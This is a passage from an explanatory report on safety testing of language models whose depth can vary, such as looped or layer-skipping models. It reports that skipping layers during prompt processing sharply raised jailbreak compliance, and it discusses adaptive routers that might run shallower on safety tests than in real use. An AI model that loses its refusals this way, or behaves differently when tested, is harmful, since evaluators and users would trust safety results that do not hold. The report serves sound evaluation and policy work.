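| Throughout | 7.6% | 7.2% |

When every layer runs, the model gives harmful answers about as often as the original model, so the skipping caused the change. The WildJailbreak percentages are consistent with a sample of 96 prompts in the first row and 250 in the others, so the rows may not be strictly comparable, but the difference is much too large for that to explain. Most of the effect comes from skipping layers while the model processes the prompt. Methods such as AVERT, which always process the prompt at full depth, might therefore preserve more of a model's refusals, though this is an inference from FlexiDepth, not a measurement of AVERT.

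The result depends on which layers run as well as how many. Li and Harris restored one layer at a time during prompt processing. Restoring layer 18 cut harmful answers from 50.0% to 21.9%, while restoring layer 32 left the rate unchanged. These rates match 16 and 7 answers out of 32, so the sample was probably small. Still, two configurations with the same average depth could differ considerably in safety, and a report that gives only the average would not show the difference.

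Skipping layers also did not save computation on these requests. FlexiDepth used 78% more arithmetic per response than the full model because its responses averaged 358 tokens instead of 123. Refusals are short, so a model that stops refusing can use more computation per response even when it uses less per token.

Li and Harris then trained their own router with feedback on whether complete answers were safe. This router reduced the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak to 30.2%, lower than FlexiDepth's rate but still more than three times the full model's.

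### From the test to the model in use

A safety result can fail to carry over in three ways, and the evidence for them differs.

**The operator serves the model at a different depth from the one tested.** Researchers have measured how this changes behaviour in released Ouro models, a safety-trained version of Huginn, and FlexiDepth. These are laboratory results, and none of the studies reports a company causing harm by testing a model at one depth and serving it at another.

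Anyone who downloads Ouro or Huginn can set the loop count, as the researchers did in the experiments above. FlexiDepth shows that outsiders can also add layer skipping to a model whose developer never intended it. The claim that people will do this to misuse a model is still an inference. When testing for dangerous capabilities, a developer has to assume that users will find the depth at which the model is most capable, because the settings in the developer's own service don't limit them.

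**A router could use less computation on the test than in real use.** This possibility follows from the designs, but these studies did not test it. The early-exit results described earlier make it plausible, because at a single threshold about half the tokens in arithmetic answers stopped early, compared with only 8% of those in Chinese explanations. A safety test made up of short English questions could therefore run at a different average depth from a long programming session. The nearest direct measurement compared harmful requests with harmless ones and found little difference. At its earliest-stopping setting, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's exit gate used an average of 2.44 loops on harmful requests and 2.40 on harmless ones.

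A tester can check for the third problem by recording the depth used for each token during the test and comparing it with logs from ordinary use. For the first problem, Azizi and colleagues recommend reporting safety as a curve over depth and training for safety at every depth the model will run at. An operator could also refuse to serve the model outside the range of depths that passed the test, but this restriction gives no protection once the weights are public.

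### What the rules require

The most detailed rules on test budgets are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is one way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies only to the few providers whose models count as posing systemic risk.

Its appendix on evaluations requires signatories to minimise "under-elicitation", meaning tests that fail to bring out what a model can do. It gives "adapting test-time compute" as one way to do this. Signatories' elicitation must at least match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and must also reflect how signatories expect the model to be used. Evaluation teams must have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Another provision requires signatories to include a safety margin for under-elicitation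 when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

The appendix's general wording seems to cover layer depth, loop counts and routing, though it doesn't mention them and sets no numerical budget. If a likely attacker could download a model and raise its loop count, a test at a low loop count would not match that attacker's abilities. According to the Code's introduction, providers should also consider the computing resources available when a model runs, because these can affect "the effectiveness of safety and security mitigations". On that reading, a provider that plans to serve a model at two loops should test the model's refusals at two loops.

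One exemption from independent external testing is hard to apply to adaptive models. Providers can skip this testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the provider must know of no difference that could foreseeably make it materially riskier. A shallower version of a model would usually meet the first condition because it is less capable. Whether it met the second would depend on whether anyone had tested its refusals at that depth. The exemption also compares one model with another, but its wording leaves open whether the same weights at a new loop count are a different model.

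Companies' commitments tend to be broader. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, the policies share an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate a model's full capabilities. That principle covers depth as well as tokens, but it doesn't specify which depths to test. In practice, companies have described their budgets in tokens and attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers with the Code, and records flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and scores based on five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

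A more basic problem is that many rules are triggered when a model is trained. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach becomes less effective as more progress comes from improvements outside the base model, including extra computation at test time. Adjustable depth is a simple example, since a user can change what the model does without any new training to trigger a rule.

### Should safety tests use the largest budget?

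The main argument for testing at the largest budget is that underestimating a model's capabilities can do more harm than overestimating them. An overestimate may lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards or delay a release, while an underestimate may put a dangerous model into use without the safeguards it needs. Developers also can't easily withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so the test has to cover budgets that will become affordable later. If the price of computation halved every year, an attack that cost $80,000 today would cost $10,000 in three years.

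Critics can reply that a test with a very large compute budget measures a use that hardly anyone could afford. Such a test is also expensive to run. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* argues that eliciting a model's capabilities now takes significant computation and time, and points to a draft of the EU Code that suggested repeating risk assessments during training, such as at every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute. A company that spends its whole evaluation budget on a few very large runs may have to test fewer kinds of risk.

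This objection is fairly strong for tokens, where the AI Security Institute's cumulative curves run up to 100 million per attempt, but much weaker for depth. Koi-4B needs only 61% more layer applications per response at four loops than at one, so anyone who can run the model at all can probably run it at full depth. The extra compute is therefore little reason to leave the full trained depth out of a safety test.

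For looped models, though, the largest budget may not produce the highest score. Ouro's accuracy falls when it runs more loops than in training, so a test at eight loops alone could underestimate its capability. A capability test should report the best score across the whole range of depths, and a refusal test should report the worst result across the same range. Picking the most extreme result exaggerates it slightly, as it does with exit thresholds, but in a safety test it is safer to overstate the risk than to understate it.

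Trends can also become harder to read if testers keep raising the budget. Suppose last year's model scored 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens and this year's scores 35% with 10 million. If last year's model would have scored 32% with 10 million tokens, only 3 points of the 15-point gain come from the new model. The same problem arises if the first test used two loops and the second used four. Testers can avoid it by running each new model at a fixed budget, in addition to searching for its highest score, and by rerunning an older model at the new budget when its weights are still available.
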